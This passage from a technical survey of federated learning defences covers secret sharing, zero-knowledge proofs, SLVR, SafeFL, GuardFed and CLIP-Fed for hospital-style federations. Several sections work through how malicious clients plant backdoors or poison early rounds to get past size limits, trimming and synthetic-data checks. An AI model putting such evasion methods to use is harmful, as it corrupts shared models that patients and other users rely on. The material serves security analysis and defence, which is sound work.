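Secret sharing splits a number into pieces, called shares, that each look random. Suppose two hospitals hold the values 7 and 5, and three servers do all arithmetic modulo 100. Each hospital picks two random shares and chooses the third so that the three add up to its value.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 41 | 85 | 81 | 7 |
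| Second hospital | 60 | 12 | 33 | 5 |
| Sum of the two shares | 1 | 97 | 14 | 12 |

Each server adds its two shares, and the three results together give the total of 12. Even if servers A and B combine their shares, they can't compute either hospital's value without server C's shares.

Addition needs no communication until the end, but multiplying two secrets does. A common method uses a prepared set of random numbers called a Beaver triple. To multiply 6 by 4, the servers also hold shares of 2, 9 and their product, 18. They reveal only the differences $6-2=4$ and $4-9=-5$, which look random because 2 and 9 are random. Then

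$$6\times 4 = 18 + 4\times 9 + (-5)\times 2 + 4\times(-5) = 24,$$

and each server can compute its share of the answer from the revealed differences and its own shares. Testing a hidden model on hidden films takes a very large number of these multiplications. Comparisons, such as finding the class with the highest score, cost even more because the servers usually have to break each number into binary digits.

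Shamir's secret sharing can also tolerate missing or false shares. To share 7, a hospital picks a random slope, say 3, and gives four other hospitals the shares 10, 13, 16 and 19, which are points on the line $7+3x$. Any two shares determine the line and its value at zero, which is the secret. One share reveals nothing, provided the arithmetic is modulo a prime.

If the third hospital falsely reports 20, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four. With only three shares, a server couldn't tell which one was false. In general, reconstructing a curve that hides the secret from $m$ colluding clients takes $m+1$ correct shares, and correcting $m$ false shares takes $3m+1$ shares in total. Systems that use this method to correct errors therefore need more than two thirds of the clients to be honest.

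### Proving that a hidden update follows a rule

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to limit the size of hidden updates. Each client first sends a commitment to every parameter. A commitment hides a number and prevents the client from changing it later.

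To prove that a parameter lies between 0 and 7, a client can commit to its three binary digits. It then proves that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1)=0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits, multiplied by 4, 2 and 1, add up to the parameter. For 5, the digits are 1, 0 and 1, and $4+0+1=5$. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which combines many of these range checks into one short proof.

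To limit an update's overall length, the client proves that the sum of the update's squared parameters is below a threshold. The client must also prove a limit on each parameter, because in modular arithmetic a large sum can wrap around to a small number. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0, so an update with a single parameter of 10 would appear to have zero length.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of proof that can cover more complicated rules. The client writes the rule as a series of additions and multiplications, and the proof shows that the client did every multiplication correctly. Suppose the rule requires $2\times3=6$ and $4\times5=20$. The client finds one polynomial through the left-hand factors, $f(x)=2x$, and one through the right-hand factors, $g(x)=2x+1$. Their product is $h(x)=4x^2+2x$, which equals 6 at $x=1$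 and 20 at $x=2$.

A client that claims $4\times5=19$ has to send a different polynomial in place of $h$. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so checking one random point will almost certainly reveal the false claim. The verifiers run the check on shares, so they never see the numbers. In EIFFeL's experiments, the probability of accepting a false proof was around one in a trillion.

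These proofs show that an update satisfies the chosen rule, but they can't show that the client trained honestly. In the earlier four-update example, a length limit of 6 would block $(-10,0)$ and $(8,-6)$, but the attackers could shorten them to $(-6,0)$ and $(4.8,-3.6)$ and prove that both comply. The four updates would then average $(0.7, 0.1)$, while the two honest ones average $(2,2)$.

### RoFL, EIFFeL and ELSA

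*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses two servers run by separate organisations, which makes the calculation much faster than RoFL's proofs. The three systems differ in which rules they can check and whom clients must trust.

| | RoFL | EIFFeL | ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Limit on an update's length or its largest parameter | Any arithmetic test of one update with public settings | Limit on length, with a limit on each parameter |
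| Servers | One | One | Two |
| Needed for privacy | Not too many clients collude with the server | Fewer than a third of clients are malicious | At least one server is honest |
| Needed for a correct result | The server follows the protocol | Fewer than a third of clients are malicious, and the server checks updates honestly | Both servers follow the protocol |
| Public data | None, if clients report the lengths of their updates | Used to set thresholds and reference updates | None for the protocol, which leaves the choice of limit open |

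RoFL can set its limit without public data by asking clients to report how long their updates are. The server takes the median and multiplies it by a constant, which is 1.5 in most of the experiments. Suppose eight honest hospitals report lengths of about 2 and two attackers report 1,000. The median is still about 2, so the limit is about 3, and the attackers have to prove that their actual updates are shorter than that. The reports reveal each update's length to the server, but Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor loss of privacy.

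Researchers disagree about what RoFL does with an invalid update. Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards it. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues object that RoFL's masks cancel only when every update is in the sum, so one invalid update forces the server to abandon the round. An attacker could then stall training, as with BaFFLe. Rathee and colleagues also say that a few malicious clients can prevent RoFL from producing a result.

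EIFFeL avoids this problem by removing invalid updates before combining the rest. A round works as follows.

1. The server publishes the rule.
2. Each client splits its update and its proof into Shamir shares and sends one encrypted share to every other client.
3. The clients check their shares and publish short summaries, from which the server works out which proofs are valid.
4. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the total.

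With ten hospitals, EIFFeL can tolerate two malicious ones. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four rules for checking updates, including a limit on the distance from a reference update and a version of the Zeno++ test. The references for both came from public data. Every client can read the rule, so an attacker can check in advance whether an update will pass.

The paper guarantees that the total includes every honest client's update, but a client counts as honest only if its update satisfies the rule. If the public archive contains no tuberculosis films and the chest clinic's update doesn't satisfy the rule, the guarantee doesn't cover the clinic. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that a client can check whether its update satisfies the rule, and would have no reason to take part if it doesn't. The experiments don't address this problem, because the public data were 10,000 examples drawn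 at random from the same training set as the clients' data.

ELSA's clients split each update between the two servers. To save the servers work, a client also sends them the random numbers they need for multiplication, and the servers verify these because the client may be malicious. The client can predict the messages that honest servers would exchange while processing its update, so it sends a short digest of them. The honest server can then detect cheating that would expose the update. This protection adds 7% to 25% to the running time. A malicious server can't read individual updates, but it can still corrupt the total or let oversized updates through.

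Researchers disagree about whether two independent servers are realistic. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a company training a model on its own users' data is unlikely to find another organisation willing to do half the work. Rathee and colleagues point to existing services that divide trust in this way, such as analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications and Firefox's collection of usage statistics. Hospitals may find a second operator more easily than a phone company would, since two members of the federation could each run a server.

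### Backdoors that a size limit doesn't stop

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much a length limit helps. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a single attacker among 30 clients in a round scaled up its update by a factor of 30 and taught the model to label sevens as ones. A similar attack on CIFAR-10 made the model label green cars as birds. A length limit prevented both attacks when the attacker took part in only one round. It also worked against an attacker who took part in every round, if the server chose the limit well.

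Rare inputs were much harder to protect. The researchers used sevens written in the European style and, for CIFAR-10, pictures of one airline's aeroplanes, which the dataset doesn't contain. With the limit in place, a single attacker who took part in every round reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Success on the common inputs stayed below 10%. Honest clients have few examples of rare inputs, so their updates do little to undo the attacker's changes to the model.

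Lycklama and colleagues argue that the limit is still valuable for phones, because an attacker would have to control a very large number of devices to be selected round after round. Hospitals usually take part in every round, so a malicious hospital already has the access the attack requires. Tuberculosis is also a rare diagnosis at nine of the ten hospitals. A tighter limit would slow the attack, but also the honest contribution of the chest clinic, the model's main source of tuberculosis films.

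A test on tuberculosis films could distinguish the clinic from the attacker. EIFFeL could run such a test only on public films, because its rules can't depend on another client's private data.

### How SLVR scores updates on clients' data

In SLVR, Choi and colleagues use secure multi-party computation to test updates on client data while keeping both hidden. Let $m$ be the largest number of malicious clients the system must tolerate. A round has five steps.

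1. Clients secret-share their updates and some of their own labelled examples among a set of computing parties.
2. For each update, the computing parties use examples from a committee of $2m+1$ clients.
3. They measure how much the update raises the model's accuracy on each committee member's examples. The resulting scores stay in shares.
4. They trim the extreme scores for each update and combine those that remain.
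5. They rank the updates, combine the best ones and reveal only the new global model.

Committee members can supply mislabelled films, which nobody can inspect because they exist only as shares. The committee therefore has $2m+1$ members. Even if all $m$ malicious clients are on it, at least $m+1$ members are honest, so the middle score falls within the range of the honest scores. BaFFLe and FLShield lack this protection when they happen to select too many malicious validators. The size requirement limits small federations. Ten hospitals can guard against at most four attackers, because five would require a committee of eleven.

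A lying member also has less freedom in SLVR than in FLShield, where it can report any number. In SLVR it chooses only the films, and the computing parties calculate the scores. To favour a malicious update, it has to supply films on which that update does better.

Suppose up to two of ten hospitals are attackers, and any attackers are on the committee of five. The protocol drops the two highest and two lowest scores for each update.

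| Update | General hospital 1 | General hospital 2 | Chest clinic | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a general hospital | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| From the chest clinic | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Malicious, damages all classes | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Malicious, damages only tuberculosis | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

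The update that damages every class still scores poorly despite the attackers' false data. But the update that damages only tuberculosis ranks above the chest clinic's honest one, because trimming removes the clinic's scores of 0.20 and −0.30 as extremes. As in BaFFLe, validators with different patients outnumber the clinic. FLShield's separate score for each class would help if enough committee members had tuberculosis films.

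Because SLVR keeps the scores hidden, it also prevents several of the leaks that voting and reporting create. For instance, the server can't see which diagnoses a hospital lacks, and it can't send a series of models and use their reported accuracy to learn what a validation set contains.

### SLVR under attack

Choi and colleagues tested SLVR with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, which implies a committee of 21. Under adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was about 0.73 with SLVR and between 0.12 and 0.29 with the baseline methods. Random guessing would score 0.10, so the weakest baseline had almost no effect.

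This gap most likely comes from the different rules used to check updates, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using public data. The "public" set consisted of 10,000 examples from the same training data as the clients' examples, so there was no mismatch to reduce accuracy. The baselines used different rules from SLVR, which measures accuracy directly and so should give a low score to an update that stays within a size limit but damages the model. To isolate the effect of the data, an experiment would have to apply SLVR's scoring rule to the clients' examples, a matched public set and a mismatched one.

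Another experiment creates a real mismatch by switching the clients' data during training from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The ten labels stay the same, but the images look very different. SLVR, which can draw new validation examples from the clients, adapted to the change, while the methods that relied on public data from before the change failed.

However, an adaptive norm bound, which limits the size of updates and uses no public data, also failed, so outdated public data can't explain all of SLVR's advantage. The client data was also newer than the public data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of using client data. An operator who labelled a few hundred new photographs after the change might recover much of the loss without using the clients' examples. The shift from handwriting to photographs is more abrupt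 than most changes a hospital federation would face, such as one hospital replacing its X-ray machines.

### The cost of computing on shares

The robustness experiment used 100 clients, but Choi and colleagues measured running time and communication with only 10 or 20. The amount of testing grows quickly with the size of the federation. If $n$ clients each send an update and each update has a committee of $2m+1$ members, the computing parties have to run $n(2m+1)$ tests per round, and also test the previous model for comparison.

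| Clients | Malicious clients, at 10% | Committee size | Tests per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 21 | 2,100 |

Going from 20 to 100 clients therefore multiplies the number of tests by 21. Some of the tests could run in parallel with more computing power, but the published timings are of little use for estimating how long a round with 100 clients would take. Each test also runs a whole neural network on shares. If a small network needs 400,000 multiplications per image and each committee member supplies ten images, a round with 100 clients takes 8.4 billion multiplications on shares. The parties can group many of these into one message, but they must still exchange messages at every layer.

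The timings also come from the faster of the two usual security settings. They assume three semi-honest computing parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn from the messages they receive. Protecting against parties that send false messages requires extra checks and takes longer. A federation of ten hospitals is about the size of the benchmark, so SLVR is more plausible there than for thousands of phones, although hospitals usually train larger networks than those in these experiments.

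Simpler rules also require a lot of time and data transfer as federations and models grow. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, an EIFFeL round took 2.4 seconds and transferred 13.3 MB per client on MNIST, compared with 20.5 seconds and 132 MB on CIFAR-10. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reached these figures by compressing the updates first. On CIFAR-10, they reduced 273,000 parameters to 10,000, which lowered the model's accuracy by about 7%.

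EIFFeL's overhead rises in proportion to the number of parameters and, for a fixed malicious share, to the square of the number of clients. Without compression, each of the 100 clients in the CIFAR-10 test would therefore transfer about 3.6 GB per round. With ten clients, this would fall to about 36 MB, which hospitals could easily manage. ELSA needs no communication between clients, and Rathee and colleagues report that it ran up to 305 times faster than RoFL on the models they tested. ELSA checks only the size of an update, so its speed can't be compared with SLVR's.

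### Who can still learn the clients' data

SLVR assumes that most of the computing parties are honest. With three parties, a single curious party learns nothing, but two that combine their shares can reconstruct every update and every validation film. This risk remains even if the clients are honest, because the computing parties hold all the shares. The three parties could all be hospitals, or a federation could choose organisations with different interests, such as a hospital, a university and a regulator.

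Secret-sharing films is riskier than testing models locally, as BaFFLe's validators do, because shares of the films leave the hospital. If two of the computing parties later collude or suffer a data breach, the films may be exposed. The hospital can limit the damage by sending fewer films, but the scores then become less precise. With ten films, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.1.

The new global model is readable in every round, and Choi and colleagues treat what it reveals as out of scope. Membership inference on the global model works as well as it would without SLVR. The model may also leak information about the validation films, because they determine which updates go into it. Suppose a malicious client sends an update that does well only if a particular patient's film is in the committee's data. If the client can tell from the new global model whether its update was included,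 it gains some evidence about that film. This attack is hypothetical, and trimming would make it harder because one committee member rarely decides the score. Differential privacy could limit both leaks, but would add noise to the model.

### Protocols from 2025 and 2026

Recent protocols are mostly designed to reduce the overhead of encrypted checks or the need to trust the server. *Armadillo* (2025) uses one server and lets it finish the round even if some clients misbehave. Each client hides its long update with a much shorter key, so the more demanding part of the protocol only has to add up the keys. ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol with the same protection, needs at least six rounds of messages, and more as the number of clients grows. Both are proven private only against a server that follows the protocol. *Armadillo* also notes that some earlier protocols claim privacy against a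 malicious server without a proof that holds once they add checks on the updates.

A dishonest server could also falsify the result by skipping the check or leaving out a hospital whose update passed. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this with proofs that the server measured the similarity of updates correctly, applied the threshold and added up only the accepted updates. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) had already proposed a way to convert several robust combination rules into protocols that withstand both malicious clients and malicious servers. One of the converted rules took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 1,000 participants and a model with 100,000 parameters, which is small by current standards.

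*PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the work between multiple servers and uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To save time, the servers do part of the work on disguised values that keep the order of the originals, so they can rank the values without learning the originals. The framework can run Krum, the trimmed mean, a length limit and FLTrust on hidden updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) similarly adds privacy protection to existing rules for combining updates and proposes no new rules.

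Running FLTrust under encryption removes its conflict with secure aggregation, but FLTrust still depends on a representative root dataset. With the mismatched archive from the earlier example, an exact encrypted version would still give a malicious update most of the weight. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because nobody could look at the rejected update.

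## Replacing real validation data with synthetic data

If a federation has no matching public archive and its hospitals won't share films, the server could generate synthetic films and test updates on those. The source material determines how closely the synthetic films resemble the hospitals' own and how much they reveal about the hospitals' patients.

| How the server gets artificial films | What it takes from the hospitals to make them | Outside material |
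|---|---|---|
| Generators that the hospitals train, or that the server trains from their updates | Generators, or separate updates | None |
| Condensation from successive global models | The early global models, which the server builds after filtering separate client models | None |
| Sampling from a statistical model of a few real records | The seed records, unless the operator has its own | Possibly the seed records |
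| Generation by pretrained models | The names of the diagnoses | The pretrained models |

In the designs described here, the server also examines each client's model separately during training, so it can't use ordinary secure aggregation.

### Generators that learn from client data

A generative model learns the patterns in a dataset and produces new examples that resemble the data. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models*, describe the main types. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator makes examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each example into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the example from the list. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers into new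 examples.

FedGuard, which Chelli and colleagues published in 2023, uses decoders that take a label as well as random numbers. Each hospital trains a decoder on its own films and sends it to the server with its classifier. The server uses the decoders to generate films of each diagnosis, tests every classifier on them and drops those with below-average accuracy. Chelli and colleagues report that FedGuard withstood flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise when up to half of 100 clients were malicious.

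PDGAN, an earlier design, needs only the updates clients already send. The server trains a GAN to reconstruct training data from those updates, tests each client's model on the reconstructed data, and removes clients whose accuracy falls below a threshold. The evaluation used images of handwritten digits and clothing.

Both designs can expose private films. Suppose the chest clinic has a single film of a rare form of tuberculosis. Its decoder can minimise its training error for that label by reproducing the film, whatever random numbers it receives. The server could then recover the film by running the decoder with that label. PDGAN has a more basic problem, because it reconstructs training data from updates, which is also the aim of gradient inversion attacks. Its reconstructions must be good to make a good test, but good reconstructions give the server the kind of films that federated learning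 was meant to keep at the hospitals.

A malicious hospital can also send a false decoder. Suppose four of ten hospitals want the model to label tuberculosis "clear". When the server requests clear films, their decoders produce films that show tuberculosis. When it requests tuberculosis films, they produce clear films with a secret mark, and the attackers' classifiers have learned to label films with that mark "tuberculosis". The table gives the accuracy the server would measure if it took equal numbers of films from every decoder and the honest hospitals' classifiers labeled every film by what it shows.

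| Classifier | Films requested as "clear" | Films requested as "tuberculosis" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Malicious | 100% | 40% | 70% |

With only two attackers, the honest classifiers would score 80% and the malicious ones 60%. In this hypothetical attack, the malicious classifiers score higher once attackers make up more than a third of the hospitals, so an honest majority isn't enough to prevent it.

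### Condensing data from global models

SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does not ask clients for generators. It looks for a small synthetic dataset that would have moved the global model along the path it actually took. The steps below include the settings for CIFAR-10.

1. In the early rounds, the server groups the clients' models with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means. It averages only the largest group and stores the resulting global model, until it has 25 of them.
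2. It creates 100 artificial images $X$ with labels $Y$.
3. It picks a stored model $w^\alpha$ at random and trains it on the artificial images for $\Delta = 15$ steps, which gives a model $\hat w$.
4. It compares $\hat w$ with the stored model from 15 rounds after $w^\alpha$, and adjusts the images and labels to bring the two closer.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has made 5,000 adjustments.
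6. In later rounds, it runs every client's model on the finished images and uses the losses to decide which clients to trust.

Steps 3 to 5 search for a solution to

$$\min_{X,Y}\ \lVert \hat w - w^{\alpha+\Delta} \rVert^2 , \qquad \hat w = \text{Train}(w^\alpha;\, X, Y, \Delta) .$$

A model with one parameter, $w$, shows what the search recovers. Suppose three equal-sized hospitals hold the values 3, 4 and 8, and the loss on a value $x$ is $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. One training step from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the global model to $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The server looks for an artificial value that would produce the same step, so $0.2x = 1$ and $x = 5$. This is the average of the hospitals' values, and no single hospital holds it.

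Dou and colleagues only require the artificial images to produce different losses for honest and malicious models, not to look like the clients' data. SafeFL has two rules for separating the models. SafeFL-ML keeps models whose loss is no higher than the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. SafeFL-CL clusters the models by loss and keeps the largest cluster.

### SafeFL's results

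The main tests used five image datasets, including handwritten characters and photographs, and 30% of clients were malicious. The attacks included "Trim", which lowers overall accuracy, and two backdoor attacks. One backdoor attack enlarges malicious updates, and the other splits its trigger among the attackers. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clients classified correctly, SafeFL-CL | FLTrust | Model accuracy, SafeFL-CL | FLTrust | Backdoor success rate, SafeFL-CL | FLTrust |
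|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% | 84% | 81% | – | – |
| Trim | 100% | 85% | 81% | 74% | – | – |
| Enlarged backdoor | 100% | 75% | 79% | 62% | 3% | 45% |
| Divided backdoor | 100% | 80% | 82% | 78% | 5% | 35% |
| Trim and divided backdoor | 96% | 88% | 83% | 77% | 3% | 20% |

Under an adaptive attack, SafeFL-CL classified 95% of clients correctly and FLTrust 70%. When each client had only three of the ten classes, SafeFL-CL classified between 92% and 99% of clients correctly. In other tests, it still performed well when 40% of clients were malicious.

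These results don't show that artificial images are better than real ones, because SafeFL-CL and FLTrust also apply different tests. FLTrust's backdoor success rate of 45% is far above the 2% that Cao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, which suggests that FLTrust's result depends heavily on the settings. A direct comparison would run SafeFL-CL's rule on 100 artificial images and then on 100 real ones.

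The published results for SafeFL-ML are inconsistent with its stated rule. The rule keeps the half of clients with the lowest losses, so when every client is honest, it classifies only 50% correctly. When 30% are malicious, it wrongly rejects at least 20 of every 100 clients, which limits its accuracy to 80%. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94% without an attack and between 89% and 95% with one, so the implementation probably used a different rule.

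The false-alarm and missed-attacker rates also fit the reported accuracy only if the labels on those two columns were swapped by mistake. With the labels corrected, SafeFL-CL rejected about 6% of honest clients and missed about 3% of malicious ones under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10.

### Poisoning the early rounds

SafeFL builds its artificial dataset once, from the first 25 of 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who corrupts those rounds can affect the check for the rest of training. If the attackers in the one-parameter example had moved the global model from 0 to −1, the server would have obtained an artificial value of −5. On that value, an honest model at 1 has a loss of 18 and a malicious model at −1 has a loss of 8, so the malicious model would score better in the server's check.

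An experiment by Dou and colleagues supports this concern. They replaced k-means with another algorithm, mean-shift, in the early rounds and left the later clustering of losses unchanged. The share of clients that SafeFL-CL classified correctly on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 79% under the Trim attack and from 100% to 72% under the divided backdoor. Less reliable early filtering therefore seems to produce a worse test later, although the researchers didn't measure how many malicious models entered the early averages.

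The early filter can also exclude honest clients. K-means might put the nine general hospitals in one group and the chest clinic in another. If this happened in all 25 rounds, the artificial films would contain almost none of the clinic's information about tuberculosis, and the clinic's later models might have unusual losses. The experiment with three classes per client doesn't test this case, because its clients are all about equally unusual.

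Dou and colleagues examined whether the artificial images bias the final model. They split CIFAR-10 into odd-numbered and even-numbered classes as a stand-in for two groups of people, and found about the same gap between the groups as under plain averaging. A gap between two halves of the data is weak evidence of how the model treats a rare class. They also describe one of the two settings as extremely uneven, although by their own definition its clients had identical distributions.

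An operator could rebuild the synthetic dataset later to keep up with changes in the clients' data, but this would give attackers a new opportunity to corrupt it.

### Why condensation adds no new information

The server computes the artificial images from global models it already has. Let $D$ be the clients' data, $W$ the stored global models and $S$ the artificial dataset. Apart from random choices that don't depend on the clients, $S$ is a calculation on $W$, so

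$$\Pr(D \mid W, S) = \Pr(D \mid W) .$$

With enough effort, the server could have inferred from the models anything it can infer from the images. The same is true of any client that saved the global models it received.

However, the images may make that inference much easier. A curious employee would need time and expertise to extract a patient's film from millions of parameters, but can look through 100 images in a few minutes. In the one-parameter example, the artificial value was an average of three hospitals' data. If only the chest clinic's films affected a parameter, the artificial data could reveal the clinic's average, and if only one film affected it, the data could reveal a feature of that film.

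The images can also reach people who never had the models. An operator might give the images to an outside auditor, assuming that artificial data are harmless, or keep them after deleting the models. The images do give these recipients new information.

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing and using several global models may expose client data, and suggest that clients add random noise to their models. At the noise level they discuss, the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 70%, although they report that SafeFL stayed close to the noise-free accuracy. They give a noise level but no privacy budget, so these figures don't show how much privacy the clients gained.

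In SafeFL itself, the artificial images are probably not the largest leak, because the server also sees every client's separate model in every round.

### Sampling from a few real records

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small set of real records and generates more using a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes the distribution of each column of data separately from the relationships between columns. The method suits tables of data, such as patients' ages and test results, better than images.

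Suppose the server has seed records that list patients' ages and lengths of stay. The method has five steps.

1. Replace each value $x$ with its rank among the seed records, $u = F(x)$. An age that exceeds 84% of the others becomes 0.84.
2. Convert the rank to the matching point on a standard bell curve, $z = \Phi^{-1}(u)$. A rank of 0.84 becomes about 1.0, because 84% of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean.
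3. Measure how the converted columns vary together, which gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Here the correlation between age and length of stay might be 0.6.
4. Draw new points from a bell-shaped distribution with that covariance. One draw might be 1.0 for age and 0.8 for length of stay.
5. Reverse the conversion with $\tilde x = F^{-1}(\Phi(\tilde z))$. The new patient has the age at the 84th percentile of the seed records, perhaps 71, and the length of stay at the 79th, perhaps nine days.

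The artificial records keep each column's distribution and the general tendency of older patients to stay longer, but they can lose more complicated relationships. If a disease is common among children and old people but rare in between, its correlation with age may be close to zero. The artificial records would then show almost no relationship between age and the disease.

GuardFed uses the artificial records in two ways. The server trains a reference model on them and computes each update's cosine similarity with the reference update, as in FLTrust. It also checks whether each client's model treats two groups of people differently. For people whose correct answer is "yes", it measures the gap between the groups in how often the model says yes. With $c_i$ as the cosine similarity, set to zero if negative, and $h_i$ as the gap, the trust score is

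$$T_i = c_i\, e^{-\tau h_i} .$$

The server averages the updates whose score exceeds a threshold. A larger $\tau$ penalises unfair models more. With $\tau = 5$ and a similarity of 0.8, a gap of 0.02 gives a score of 0.72 and a gap of 0.30 gives 0.18.

### GuardFed's results

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested GuardFed on two datasets, COMPAS, which is used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and Adult, which is used to predict income. The server held 1% of the original training data as a seed and generated synthetic data equal to another 4%. In each round it selected 20 of 100 clients, and 20% of them were malicious. The table gives results for unevenly divided data under an attack in which some attackers lower the model's accuracy while others falsify their records of race or sex.

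| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap between groups | Adult accuracy | Adult gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 65.5% | 0.152 | 82.2% | 0.055 |
| Plain averaging | 54.6% | 0.034 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.3% | 0.258 | 82.1% | 0.018 |
| FLTrust | 63.2% | 0.217 | 81.7% | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

The small gaps for plain averaging under attack are misleading, because a model that is close to guessing makes similar mistakes for everyone. GuardFed clearly does better than the other methods on COMPAS. On Adult, the coordinate-wise median does almost as well without any server data, and its gap is smaller than GuardFed's (0.020 against 0.051) when the clients' data are evenly divided. GuardFed's advantage over FLTrust may come largely from its fairness score, which FLTrust doesn't have.

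GuardFed's accuracy varied by less than 1.5% as the share of attackers rose from none to half. However, the "highly" uneven data were less uneven than that label implies. The researchers used a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 5. If this set each client's mix of two classes, about 95% of clients would have between 21% and 79% of each class, so few would be as unusual as the chest clinic.

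They also used synthetic records to enlarge the server's dataset from the 1% seed to 10% of the training data. Both accuracy and fairness improved, so the synthetic records appear to help training. But the researchers didn't compare them with an equal number of real records, so they didn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using synthetic records instead.

Generating more synthetic records can't correct errors in the seed. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease and the server has 100 seed records. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/100}$, or 4 percentage points, so the seed could show a rate of 28%. A million synthetic records would reproduce the 28% almost exactly. Even a large seed causes the same problem if it is biased, and a disease that is absent from the seed will be absent from every synthetic record.

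The privacy risk is to the people whose records are in the seed. If the hospitals supply the seed, the server sees those records in full, while the other 99% stay at the hospitals. If the operator shares the artificial records, they give these people limited protection, because step 5 takes its values from the seed. One patient's unusual test result could therefore appear unchanged in an artificial record.

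### Using a pretrained vision-language model

A server can also use knowledge from a model trained outside the federation. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify an image by comparing it with written labels, without further training for the task. CLIP-Fed, the defence in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses CLIP to repair the global model after the server has combined the updates.

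CLIP still needs images, so the server must build a labelled dataset covering every class. It gives class names to a generative model, which adds details such as a cloudy sky behind an aeroplane and produces images. The server then adjusts the images to match the statistics of the target dataset. This uses no client images, but the operator has to know the classes and roughly what the clients' images look like.

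The server also adds noise to the generated images to make the repair more effective against triggers. It first puts a visible trigger on a clean image and measures which spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, change most. It then adds random noise at those frequencies to the generated images and keeps their correct labels. This teaches the model to ignore such disturbances, but the choice of frequencies relies on the attacker's trigger being similar to the one the operator tried.

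In each round, the server clusters the clients' models and averages a cluster that contains at least half of them. It then trains the average on the generated images. One part of the training moves the model's internal representation of each class towards CLIP's. Another minimises

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{CLIP}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{global}}),$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual loss on the correct labels and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the global model's answers are from CLIP's.

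Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed with 100 clients on three versions of CIFAR. The table includes FLAME, which clusters clients' models and adds noise but needs no server data. The last two columns show results on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are much rarer than others, with 40% of clients malicious.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy with rare classes | Backdoor success rate |
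|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 78.9% | 96.1% | 68.0% | 97.6% |
| FLTrust | 73.5% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.0% |
| FLAME | 70.8% | 3.6% | 66.5% | 10.6% |
| CLIP-Fed | 81.5% | 2.8% | 72.2% | 4.9% |

These results are for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. On CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed also kept the success rates of three other backdoors below 2%.

Since FLAME stops most of the backdoor by clustering and adding noise, much of CLIP-Fed's protection may also come from clustering. CLIP-Fed's clearest advantage over FLAME on CIFAR-10 is its accuracy, which is almost 11 percentage points higher. When Gai and colleagues removed each part of the repair in turn, the backdoor success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3% or 7.4%, depending on the part removed. They didn't report results for clustering alone or for the same repair with real images.

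Part of the higher accuracy probably comes from CLIP's pretraining. CIFAR-10 shows everyday subjects, such as aeroplanes and cats, that CLIP can recognise without help from the clients. On CIFAR-100, which has finer categories, CLIP-Fed was less accurate than FEDCPA, a defence that compares clients' most important parameters (45.5% against 47.7%). FEDCPA's backdoor success rate was slightly higher, though (1.2% against 0.4%).

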